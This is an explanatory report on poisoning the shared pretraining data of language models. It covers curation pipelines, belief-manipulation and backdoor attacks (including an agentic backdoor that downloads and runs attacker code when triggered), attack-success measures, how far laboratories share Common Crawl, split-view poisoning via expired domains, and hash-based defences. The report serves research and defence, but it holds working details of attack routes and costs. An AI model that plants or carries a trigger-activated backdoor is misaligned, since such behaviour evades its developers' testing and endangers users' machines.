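# Poisoning of shared pretraining data: feasibility, persistence and defences

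## What pretraining corpora are and what poisoning means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous quantity of existing writing. This writing, called the pretraining corpus, comes mostly from the public web. Many developers draw on the same few sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that provides free copies of billions of web pages. Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let strangers add text to theirs. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to make a model trained on it behave as the attacker wants. If several developers use the same source, one tampered page could affect several models.

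### From crawl to assistant

Most laboratories publish little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports starting from 104 Common Crawl releases, none later than December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents.

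They put these through a curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns a raw crawl into a training corpus. A text extractor stripped out the page code. Simple rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, cut them to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted the remaining documents by topic and estimated quality into 480 bins, and the team chose how much to draw from each. The best-scoring text could appear up to seven times in the final mix, while low-scoring text could be left out entirely.

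The result contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words, the units in which a model processes text) in 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

During pretraining, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows a little more likely. The procedure does not check who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

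Olmo 3 then went through two shorter stages, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers; and in reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for answers that pass a check. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in post-training for the Olmo 3 family, less than a hundredth of what pretraining used.

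Other developers describe a similar process. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training a model on 20.7 trillion tokens. The Common Crawl pages in its training data, which run up to October 2025, went through extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication and filtering by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 outlines the process in one paragraph, without quantities. The data included public web pages, some from the company's own crawler, along with public and private datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic deduplicated and classified the data, then pretrained and post-trained the model.

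### Why nobody reads the corpus

Looking at every document in the final Olmo 3 mix for one second each, without a break, would take about 123 years, and the raw crawl behind it would take about 8,000. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, call manual verification of individual documents "virtually impossible". Developers therefore use software to filter nearly every page, mostly by features of form such as length, language, repetition and resemblance to writing they consider good. A fluent but false paragraph on a tidy page has none of the defects that these filters target.

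A developer that finds poison only after pretraining may also have to train the model again from scratch, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, including the two shorter stages, took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors. Post-training data is easier to guard, because there is far less of it and developers often check it by hand.

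### What an attacker might want

In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The definition excludes accidental errors in a corpus and adversarial prompts given to a model after training.

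An attacker may aim to make the whole model worse, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Early attackers did this to spam filters by sending them junk mail filled with harmless words until the filters began blocking legitimate messages. This kind of damage is easy to notice because it lowers the model's ordinary performance scores.

A subtler aim is to shift what the model tells everyone about some topic. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation, where "belief" means only the answer the model tends to give. They trained models to favour one brand over another and to make false claims, such as that California has a larger area than Texas. Any user who asks the question gets the tilted answer without having to type a special phrase, so the technique would suit a company that wants to promote its products or a government that wants to spread its version of events.

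Security researchers worry most about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant three, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) targeted an agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer. The behaviour they planted was a command that downloads and runs whatever code the attacker has put online. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in normal text, the attacker must still get it into the model's input later, but no further step is needed if it is ordinary text that turns up in the victim's own work.

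Inconsistent terminology makes papers on poisoning hard to compare. In the language-model papers, "denial of service" usually means a backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense after a trigger and work normally otherwise, although the term sounds like NIST's availability poisoning. Graf and colleagues classify attacks that cause nonsense on chosen phrases as "degrading model quality", together with attacks that get a model to produce harmful output. Comparing studies therefore requires checking whether the behaviour in each one needs a trigger.

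### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor, and how researchers measure one

A developer tests a model by giving it questions and scoring the answers. If no question contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the scores look normal. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless, because there are about 141 trillion strings of just ten lower-case letters, and the developer doesn't know the trigger's length, its alphabet, or what the planted behaviour would look like.

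In experiments without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the output of models backdoored to produce gibberish from that of clean models by the measure they used. Hu and colleagues tested models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on a set of standard benchmarks. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned models 58.3%. On a separate test of ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples. Hu and colleagues conclude that capability testing on clean inputs gives "no hint" of the backdoor.

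Belief manipulation falls somewhere in between. It needs no trigger, so a tester could find it, but only by asking about the right topic. Even then, a question such as which printer is more reliable may have no agreed answer to check the model's response against.

Researchers can test for a backdoor more easily than developers can, because they know the trigger they planted. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds two measures of how specific the backdoor is to its trigger. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is how often it behaves normally when the input contains a lookalike of the trigger, which matters because a backdoor that lookalikes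 can activate is easier to discover by accident.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. Souly and colleagues count single outputs in their experiments on making a model switch language. The headline figures of Hu and colleagues use 32 attempts per prompt and count a success if any one of them produces the malicious command. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², which is about 28% when *p* is 1% and about 81% when *p* is 5%. Hu and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that gives the attacker control of a machine, but the 32-attempt rate would be a poor guide to how often a single user gets a bad answer.

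For gibberish, researchers use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ),

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high.

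Studies use two versions of the measure. Zhang and colleagues have a separate model score each response and count it as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, which means roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues generate text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and report how much higher the perplexity is with it. Anthropic, which ran that study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says in its summary that a rise above 50 already indicates clear degradation. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the first is a level of perplexity and the second is an increase.

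Experimenters often study gibberish output because they can measure it on a model straight out of pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. The largest pretraining experiments therefore concern a behaviour that is only a nuisance, and applying their numbers to more harmful behaviours takes some care.

### What the outsider can and cannot do

Most of this research assumes an attacker with no inside access. Graf and colleagues describe such an attacker most fully. Their attacker can read and publish on the web like anyone else, and can run the data-filtering tools that developers have made public. The attacker does not know or control which pages a crawler will visit, and cannot see the training code, the data or the weights. The attacker's influence on the final corpus is therefore indirect and depends on chance. Hu and colleagues also assume that their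 attacker does not know the mixture of clean data, the post-training, or the format in which the finished agent receives its instructions.

Some outsiders can make their content more likely to end up in the training data. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset's maintainers have looked at it. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a short-lived edit to a site just before a scheduled copy is taken. Attackers who can alter post-training data, such as employees and data contractors, have much more direct control.

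The experiments that train poisoned models start with the poison already in the corpus, so they skip a large obstacle for an outsider. Zhang and colleagues allow poison to make up as much as 0.1% of all tokens, as do Hu and colleagues. For Olmo 3 that would be about 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what its makers took from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Souly and colleagues instead fix the number of poisoned documents, which is closer to what one person could write, but they also assume that the documents get into the corpus. These studies establish what happens to a model if the poison gets in. A claim that "anyone can poison a model" also needs evidence that anyone can get it in.

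### Poisoned in training, or misled by a search

Many chatbots now search the web while answering, and a false page can mislead them without affecting their training. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Commenters on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, discussed the hoax under a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), and many people use that phrase for hoaxes like this one.

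When a page changes a chatbot's answers overnight, it does so because the search tool fetched the page and gave its text to the model. Pretraining is too slow to explain such a change, since even a quick turnaround from crawl to finished model takes months. Olmo 3 came out about a year after the last page in its crawl. Germain attributed his success, and a rival reporter's failure to unseat him, mainly to search ranking.

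Misleading search results are easier to fix than poisoned pretraining data. When a search has misled a model, turning search off restores the old answer, and the chatbot can often link to the page responsible. Poisoned pretraining data affects the model's weights, so deleting the page doesn't change models already trained, and the chatbot has no link to the source. The two can also combine. The same false page may mislead a model through search today and enter a pretraining corpus next year, and a backdoor planted in training may be activated later by a trigger on a web page.

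The training-time risk depends on which data sources the laboratories share, because a tampered source that only one laboratory uses affects only that laboratory. It also depends on how planted material gets in, how much of it survives curation, how much of it a model must be trained on before its behaviour changes, and whether the change lasts through post-training. These factors determine which defences are worthwhile.

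## Establishing how far the laboratories share their data

A single poisoned page could compromise several laboratories at once only if they draw on the same source, the page gets into several of their corpora, and the models trained on those corpora then misbehave in the same way. There is good evidence that laboratories share sources, only indirect evidence that the same poisoned page would reach several of them, and almost no evidence about whether their models would then misbehave in the same way.

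### The common sources and who runs them

Common Crawl is the largest shared source by far. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google. He feared that Google's store of web data would make the company a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted researchers and small companies to have the same kind of data. A small staff runs the crawler, and for most of the project's history its users were mainly academics. Common Crawl now publishes a new archive about once a month; the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages.

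Common Crawl doesn't vet these pages for training. It keeps hate speech and other unpleasant material because some researchers want to study it. Developers therefore filter the archives themselves or take a version that someone else has filtered. Common Crawl lists several of these filtered versions, including Google's C4 (2019), Pile-CC (2020) from the research group EleutherAI, RefinedWeb (2023) from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and FineWeb (2024) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two other widely used open corpora are DCLM, which a group of universities and companies published in 2024, and Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's corpus for Olmo 3.

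Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies all of DCLM, all of FineWeb and 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Its share of the final Olmo 3 mix is lower, at 76.1%, because that figure counts tokens rather than documents, and an academic PDF has far more tokens than a typical web page. The 76.1% also reflects the team's decisions about how much to take from each part of the pool. A developer who combines FineWeb with DCLM gets data filtered in two different ways, but all of it comes from Common Crawl.

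Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Volunteers write it, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the site and publishes regular snapshots. Wikipedia has more influence than its size suggests, because developers often use it as the example of good writing when they train quality filters. Most public code comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where anyone can post a project. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that ready-made snapshots of Wikipedia and Common Crawl discourage researchers from doing their own scraping, so more of them rely on the same copies.

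The best count of how many models share Common Crawl is now dated. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* (2024) finds that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on it. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. But in a later petition, *Tell OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft*, Mozilla complained that nobody outside Microsoft, Google or Meta knew whether those companies' products used Common Crawl at all.

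### What the closed laboratories disclose

In 2024, the biggest companies may not have needed Common Crawl. Baack reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI had their own crawlers, while almost every other developer that published details seemed to rely on Common Crawl.

European law has since produced better evidence. The EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. Regulators have been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The template calls for the name of any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data a developer used in a given medium, such as text or images, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. It also calls for a summary of the top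 10% of the domains the developer scraped, PYMNTS reports.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists one public dataset by name, Common Crawl. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these documents, and its review *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records Common Crawl as the only dataset that Anthropic describes. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) list no datasets by name.

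| Model | Public dataset named | Developer's own crawler | Models named as sources of synthetic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Common Crawl | GPTBot | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Common Crawl | ClaudeBot | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | None | Google's crawlers | Gemini 3 family |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | None | xAI Web Crawler | Grok, plus unnamed internal models |

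So at least two leading laboratories share Common Crawl. These documents don't establish whether Google and xAI use it too. Where the template asks for a list of large public datasets, Google describes sectors such as education and law. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions public datasets that are "readily downloadable" but doesn't name them. A missing list could mean that no single dataset passed the 3% threshold, or that the company chose not to fill in the form properly.

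In its answers to a Stanford transparency index, published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name its five largest public datasets because detailed reporting could "facilitate data poisoning". This argument has some merit for obscure sources, since an attacker who knows that a laboratory uses a neglected website can concentrate on poisoning it. It has much less merit for Common Crawl, which any attacker would guess first.

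Even the laboratories that name Common Crawl reveal little about how they use it. OpenAI's summary gives the amount of text in GPT-6 Astra's training data only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that the template requires developers to state whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it they used, and that nobody audits the answers. A laboratory that took most of its text from Common Crawl and one that took a twentieth could give identical answers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers don't state which of Common Crawl's archives they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled itself.

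Coverage is improving. The Dublin group had found 39 summaries in early August 2026. Its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, and names another 46 models that should have a summary but apparently do not. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too, but the list still has none from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other major Chinese developers.

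Smaller and more open projects disclose far more about their data. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), for example, names FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, as a primary source for its Apertus model. The overlap extends beyond Common Crawl. *Common Corpus* (2025) notes that several laboratories, including Meta and Microsoft, used Books3, a collection of books that later drew legal challenges.

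### Whether one page reaches several corpora

Two laboratories can both use Common Crawl and still train on different pages. They may start from different monthly archives, and each discards most of what it starts with.

Developers' data overlaps completely only when they download the same finished corpus. Anyone who trains on the published version of C4 gets the same pages, including any poisoned ones. Research groups have a reason to use familiar data, because it makes their results comparable. Baack gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that included a filtered version of Common Crawl in its corpus because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

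When developers do their own filtering, the overlap depends on how similar their filters are. Suppose two curation pipelines each keep one in ten pages of a certain kind. A given page has a one in a hundred chance of ending up in both corpora if the pipelines' decisions are unrelated, and a one in ten chance if the pipelines are identical. Real pipelines probably fall in between, because developers borrow one another's tools. Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text from web pages. Many developers also train their quality filters on similar reference text, such as Wikipedia or, as with Pile-CC, pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides the web addresses in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX, so that others can measure how much different filters agree. Two corpora that share an address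 may still contain different text, since the page may have changed between crawls.

Agreement between filters matters much more for a single page than for a large campaign. If two pipelines each keep one page in ten, an attacker who posts 10,000 similar pages can expect about 1,000 of them in each corpus, whether or not the filters keep the same ones. Where the filters disagree, the two models would learn from different copies of the same message. Variety among filters therefore stops a large campaign only at laboratories whose filters are much stricter than average for that kind of text. Graf and colleagues measured how often planted comments survive filtering only for the Dolma 3 filters, so the variation between laboratories is unknown.

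Laboratories that run private crawlers can also collect the same poisoned pages, because GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's crawler all visit the public web, and a poisoned page that stays online is available to each of them. A private crawl does protect a laboratory from tampering inside someone else's archive. It also helps against short-lived edits, because a change that lasts a few minutes affects only crawls made during that time. Access can differ too, since a site that blocks one crawler may admit another. Mozilla reported that Facebook and the New York Times, among others, blocked Common Crawl from most or all of their pages.

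### Whether several models then misbehave alike

To test this directly, researchers would plant the same pages in a raw crawl, pass the crawl through several developers' pipelines, train a model on each result and apply each developer's own post-training. The pretraining experiments by the teams of Zhang, Souly, Hu and Graf were much narrower, because each team trained models only with its own recipe.

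Graf and colleagues come closest, because they gave the same poison to models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They wrote short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as one aircraft maker over another, and mixed them into web text from Dolma 3 at rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens. They checked which company each model assigned a higher probability in similar sentences it had not seen. Immediately after pretraining, models of every size had shifted towards the favoured company by roughly the same amount, particularly at the higher poisoning rates.

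The models diverged after fine-tuning on the same clean examples. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If the same post-training has such different effects on models that differ only in size, two laboratories with different post-training could easily get different results from the same poison. The models' agreement before fine-tuning is also weak evidence that GPT and Claude would respond alike, since all five models shared an architecture and a source of clean data, and were far smaller than commercial models.

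Models from rival laboratories can also be expected to behave alike in some ways for a more general reason. They agree on many ordinary facts, such as national capitals, because these facts appear all over the web and in every laboratory's corpus. A false claim repeated widely enough could presumably spread in the same way, especially on an obscure subject where few pages contradict it. The argument is weaker for a backdoor, because the web has no comparable mass of text that would teach every model to run a malicious command when it encounters a particular string.

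### Models that learn from other models

Laboratories also share data when they train new models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that existing models have written. A list of websites doesn't show this sharing. If an older model has learned a false claim, the claim can pass to a newer model even if the newer one was not trained on the original page.

OpenAI says it uses third-party models for some of this work but does not name them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes synthetic data "generated by other models", and the Dublin reviewers found no list of such models in the company's summary for Claude Opus 5. Nobody outside the laboratories can check whether two of them use the same third-party model. If they do, its errors could reach both.

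Developers also have models rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison and found that rewriting removed the strange-looking strings used to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims in favour of a company. Rewriting is meant to discard clutter and keep a passage's meaning, which is the part that belief manipulation relies on.

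The same difference probably applies to text that a poisoned model writes from scratch. A model with a false belief may repeat it whenever the subject comes up, but a backdoor's trigger would rarely come up, so most of the text should contain no sign of the planted behaviour. Belief manipulation therefore seems more likely to spread through such text, although Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, not whether poison passes from one laboratory's model to another's.

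Most of the synthetic data that laboratories identify comes from their own models. OpenAI used three versions of GPT-5 to make data for GPT-6 Astra, and Google used Gemini 3 models for Gemini 3. Synthetic data therefore links a company's successive models more closely than it links rival companies. It also makes poisoning harder to remove, because a laboratory that deletes a poisoned page from its crawl may still train a new model on the same false claim in data generated by an earlier model.

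The laboratories' training data also differs because they use other private sources. OpenAI trains on some users' ChatGPT conversations and on material from commercial partners, and it pays professionals to create examples of their work. xAI trains on posts from X, the social network, unless users opt out. Each laboratory also decides how often to repeat the text it likes best, as the Olmo 3 team did, so the same poisoned page could be repeated far more often in one corpus than in another. Adding clean private data lowers the share of poisoned documents, but this may not help much if, as Souly and colleagues found, their number matters more.

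### Why a shared source also helps defenders

If everyone downloads from the same place, a repair there can protect everyone who downloads afterwards. Carlini and colleagues found weaknesses in ten popular image datasets and told the maintainers, six of whom adopted the integrity checks the team recommended. The team also supplied a patch for the most popular tool for downloading such datasets. If every laboratory had gathered its images separately, each would have had to find and fix the problem itself.

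Common Crawl offers similar advantages for text. Its archives are public, so outside researchers who suspect a poisoning campaign can search for it, which they cannot do with the pages that GPTBot or ClaudeBot has collected. In 2025 Common Crawl also began distributing quality and category labels from IBM's GneissWeb project alongside its data. It could send warnings about suspicious pages to every user of the archive in the same way, although the GneissWeb labels were not designed to find poison.

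However, a repair does not fix copies that developers have already made. Mozilla found that the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl are not updated after publication, though developers go on using them for years. Removing a page from the original archive would not remove it from C4 or undo its effect on models already trained on C4. Common Crawl's reliability in removing pages is also disputed. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl in 2025 of misleading publishers about its practices, and that its executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied this.

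Secrecy about training data makes the problem worse. If Common Crawl's staff discovered that someone had tampered with thousands of pages in the October 2026 archive, they would have no public record of which laboratories had trained on it. They could post a notice, but each laboratory would have to see it and check its own data.

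## Securing datasets distributed as lists of web addresses

Every developer who downloads the same Common Crawl archive gets the same stored pages. Publishers of large image datasets, however, usually release a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to fetch them from the original websites. Carlini and colleagues call such a list a distributed dataset. The list stays fixed after publication, but whoever controls a listed website can change the image there at any time.

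Split-view poisoning exploits this gap. It is called that because the publisher saw one version of the dataset and later downloaders get another. The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list. But the list is public, so the attacker knows which addresses the dataset uses, and an attacker who keeps control of one doesn't need to know when the next download will happen.

Only people who download the images after the change receive the altered versions. A laboratory that downloaded them in 2022 still has the originals, but one that uses the same list today may receive altered images.

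### Why the problem mainly concerns images

According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), curators extract image addresses and their descriptions from Common Crawl's pages, download the images, filter them, and release the surviving addresses and descriptions without the images. LAION, the nonprofit behind several of the largest lists, calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet" in *Questions, answered* and says it discarded its copies of the photos after analysing them.

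Size is one reason to distribute image datasets as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B lists more than five billion images. According to the documentation for *img2dataset*, the most popular tool for downloading images from such lists, they take up 240 terabytes even after the tool has shrunk them. The text of the final Olmo 3 mix would need roughly a tenth of that, at about four characters a token. Carlini and colleagues also cite privacy and copyright, which make it riskier to distribute other people's photographs than links to them.

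Text corpora such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma 3 contain the text itself. Someone who buys a lapsed domain today can't alter the text those corpora already hold from it, but can publish new text there that future crawls may collect.

At least one text dataset is an exception because of copyright law. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, processed 122 million documents from German academic websites. Following LAION's example, they released only an index of addresses and annotations, because EU law leaves it unclear whether they may redistribute the text. When they tried to recover a sample of the documents in August 2026, they could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. If other European projects make the same choice, split-view poisoning will become a concern for text too.

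### How much of the data was for sale

Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could register expired domain names, which is easier than breaking into a website or pressuring its owner. A domain name eventually lapses if its holder stops paying to renew it, and anyone can then register it. Attackers had already exploited this outside machine learning, for example by taking over names that once belonged to banks.

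The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record, which rules out most temporary faults. They then checked which expired domains a registrar listed for sale, left out those held by speculators, and estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives their results for eight of the datasets, and the state of each one's image hashes (file fingerprints, explained below) when they revised the paper.

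| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Obtainable for $1,000 | Image hashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the team's warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the team's warning |
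| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the team's warning |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the team's warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Already present |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Already present |

The oldest lists have the most expired domains because their websites have had the longest time to disappear. But new lists can also be vulnerable. COYO-700M was released on August 30, 2022, while the study was under way, and on that day $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

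At July 2023 prices, a smaller budget of about $60 a year would still have paid for 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

These prices are more than three years old. Later downloads don't provide newer prices, but they show that links have continued to fail. The best evidence concerns CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images that Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues published with *DataComp* (2023). They had downloaded every image by March 2023. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that 21.4% of the images in CommonPool's smallest version failed to download in April 2025.

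*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger attempt to download from DataComp's addresses. By early April 2026 the researchers had tried 371.8 million addresses, of which 23.9% failed. In 2.9% of cases the cause was an unknown domain name. This is the closest recent figure to the "expired" column in the table, although it comes from ordinary download errors rather than four separate lookups, and some of those names may not be for sale.

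### Whether anyone was still downloading the lists

Buying a domain would achieve little if everyone who wanted a dataset already had it. To check whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each list and logged incoming requests for twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading tools skip, and the home page offered to return the domain to its former owner.

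The team's domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. The team therefore counted a dataset download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one on each of the six. At least half of the address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions, 64 of 2,401 internet addresses a month met these conditions.

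Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads over six months that a malicious domain owner could have poisoned. In a talk, they said that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the previous six months had trusted them not to poison it.

The count probably misses some downloads, because a laboratory that splits the job among many machines could fail the test. It also understates the reach of the largest lists, because people rarely download those in full and more often use a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose addresses come from the parent list. However, the logs don't show how many of the people who downloaded the data went on to train a model.

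### What a thousand altered images did

To test whether so few images could affect a model, the team altered a copy of LAION-400M on their own computers and trained a CLIP model on it. They changed only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000, and they left the captions as they were. CLIP models learn which images and captions belong together, and developers use them to classify pictures and to filter other datasets. Earlier poisoning experiments on such models had let the attacker rewrite captions and had used datasets of about three million images, less than a hundredth the size of LAION-400M.

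The researchers chose ten pictures and tried to make the model give each one a particular wrong label. They altered 1,000 images for each picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and succeeded with six of the ten. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe. They again altered 1,000 images for each picture, and succeeded with nine.

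The 60% success rate comes from ten targets, each classified once by the model. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. To save money, the team ran all twenty attacks in the same training run, so the model saw up to 20,000 altered images in total, or 0.005% of the dataset. Each successful attack changed the classification of one chosen picture. That could matter a great deal for a moderation system, but it is much narrower than degrading the model or changing how it treats a whole category of pictures.

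The two best-known figures, a $60 cost and a 60% chance of success, rest on different assumptions and should not be combined. The $60 pays for a certain number of images regardless of their captions, while the 60% comes from a simulation that assumed a budget of $1,000.

A change in training practice since then may help. According to Oh and colleagues, developers of image generators now routinely replace web captions with longer ones written by another model. If that model captions the files after a developer downloads them, a swapped image gets a description of what it actually shows instead of keeping the old, mismatched caption. Oh and colleagues were studying caption quality and did not test this. The benefit would be lost if a later user downloaded the images again and paired them with the stored captions.

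### How a hash check works

The remedy is an old one from computer security. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard type for which nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The check has three steps:

1. While building the dataset, the publisher computes a hash of each image file exactly as it arrived, before any resizing, and adds it to the list beside the address and caption.
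2. Later, a developer's downloading tool fetches whatever is now at the address and computes the hash of that file.
3. The tool compares the two hashes. If they match, it keeps the image. If they differ, it discards the image, and the caption goes unused.

The publisher can share hashes instead of images. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up less than 200 gigabytes, under a thousandth of the space the shrunken images need.

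The hash check protects only against changes at the listed websites. The developer still has to trust the publisher and receive the genuine list, because anyone able to alter the list could also alter the hashes. Public logs of dataset versions would make such changes easier to detect.

The reviewers who accepted Carlini and colleagues' paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where publishers have neglected a standard precaution, and so reveals no new flaw. The team replied that the publishers of every large dataset of the past decade had neglected it. They compared this to software vulnerabilities that remain common even though programmers know how to prevent them. For someone deciding whether to use a particular dataset, the reply matters more than the objection, because the dataset is protected only if its publisher took the precaution.

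### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with image hashes, and hardly anyone used them. The team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check the hashes.

Six datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the team's warning: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to img2dataset, which could protect many users at once because that tool made about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

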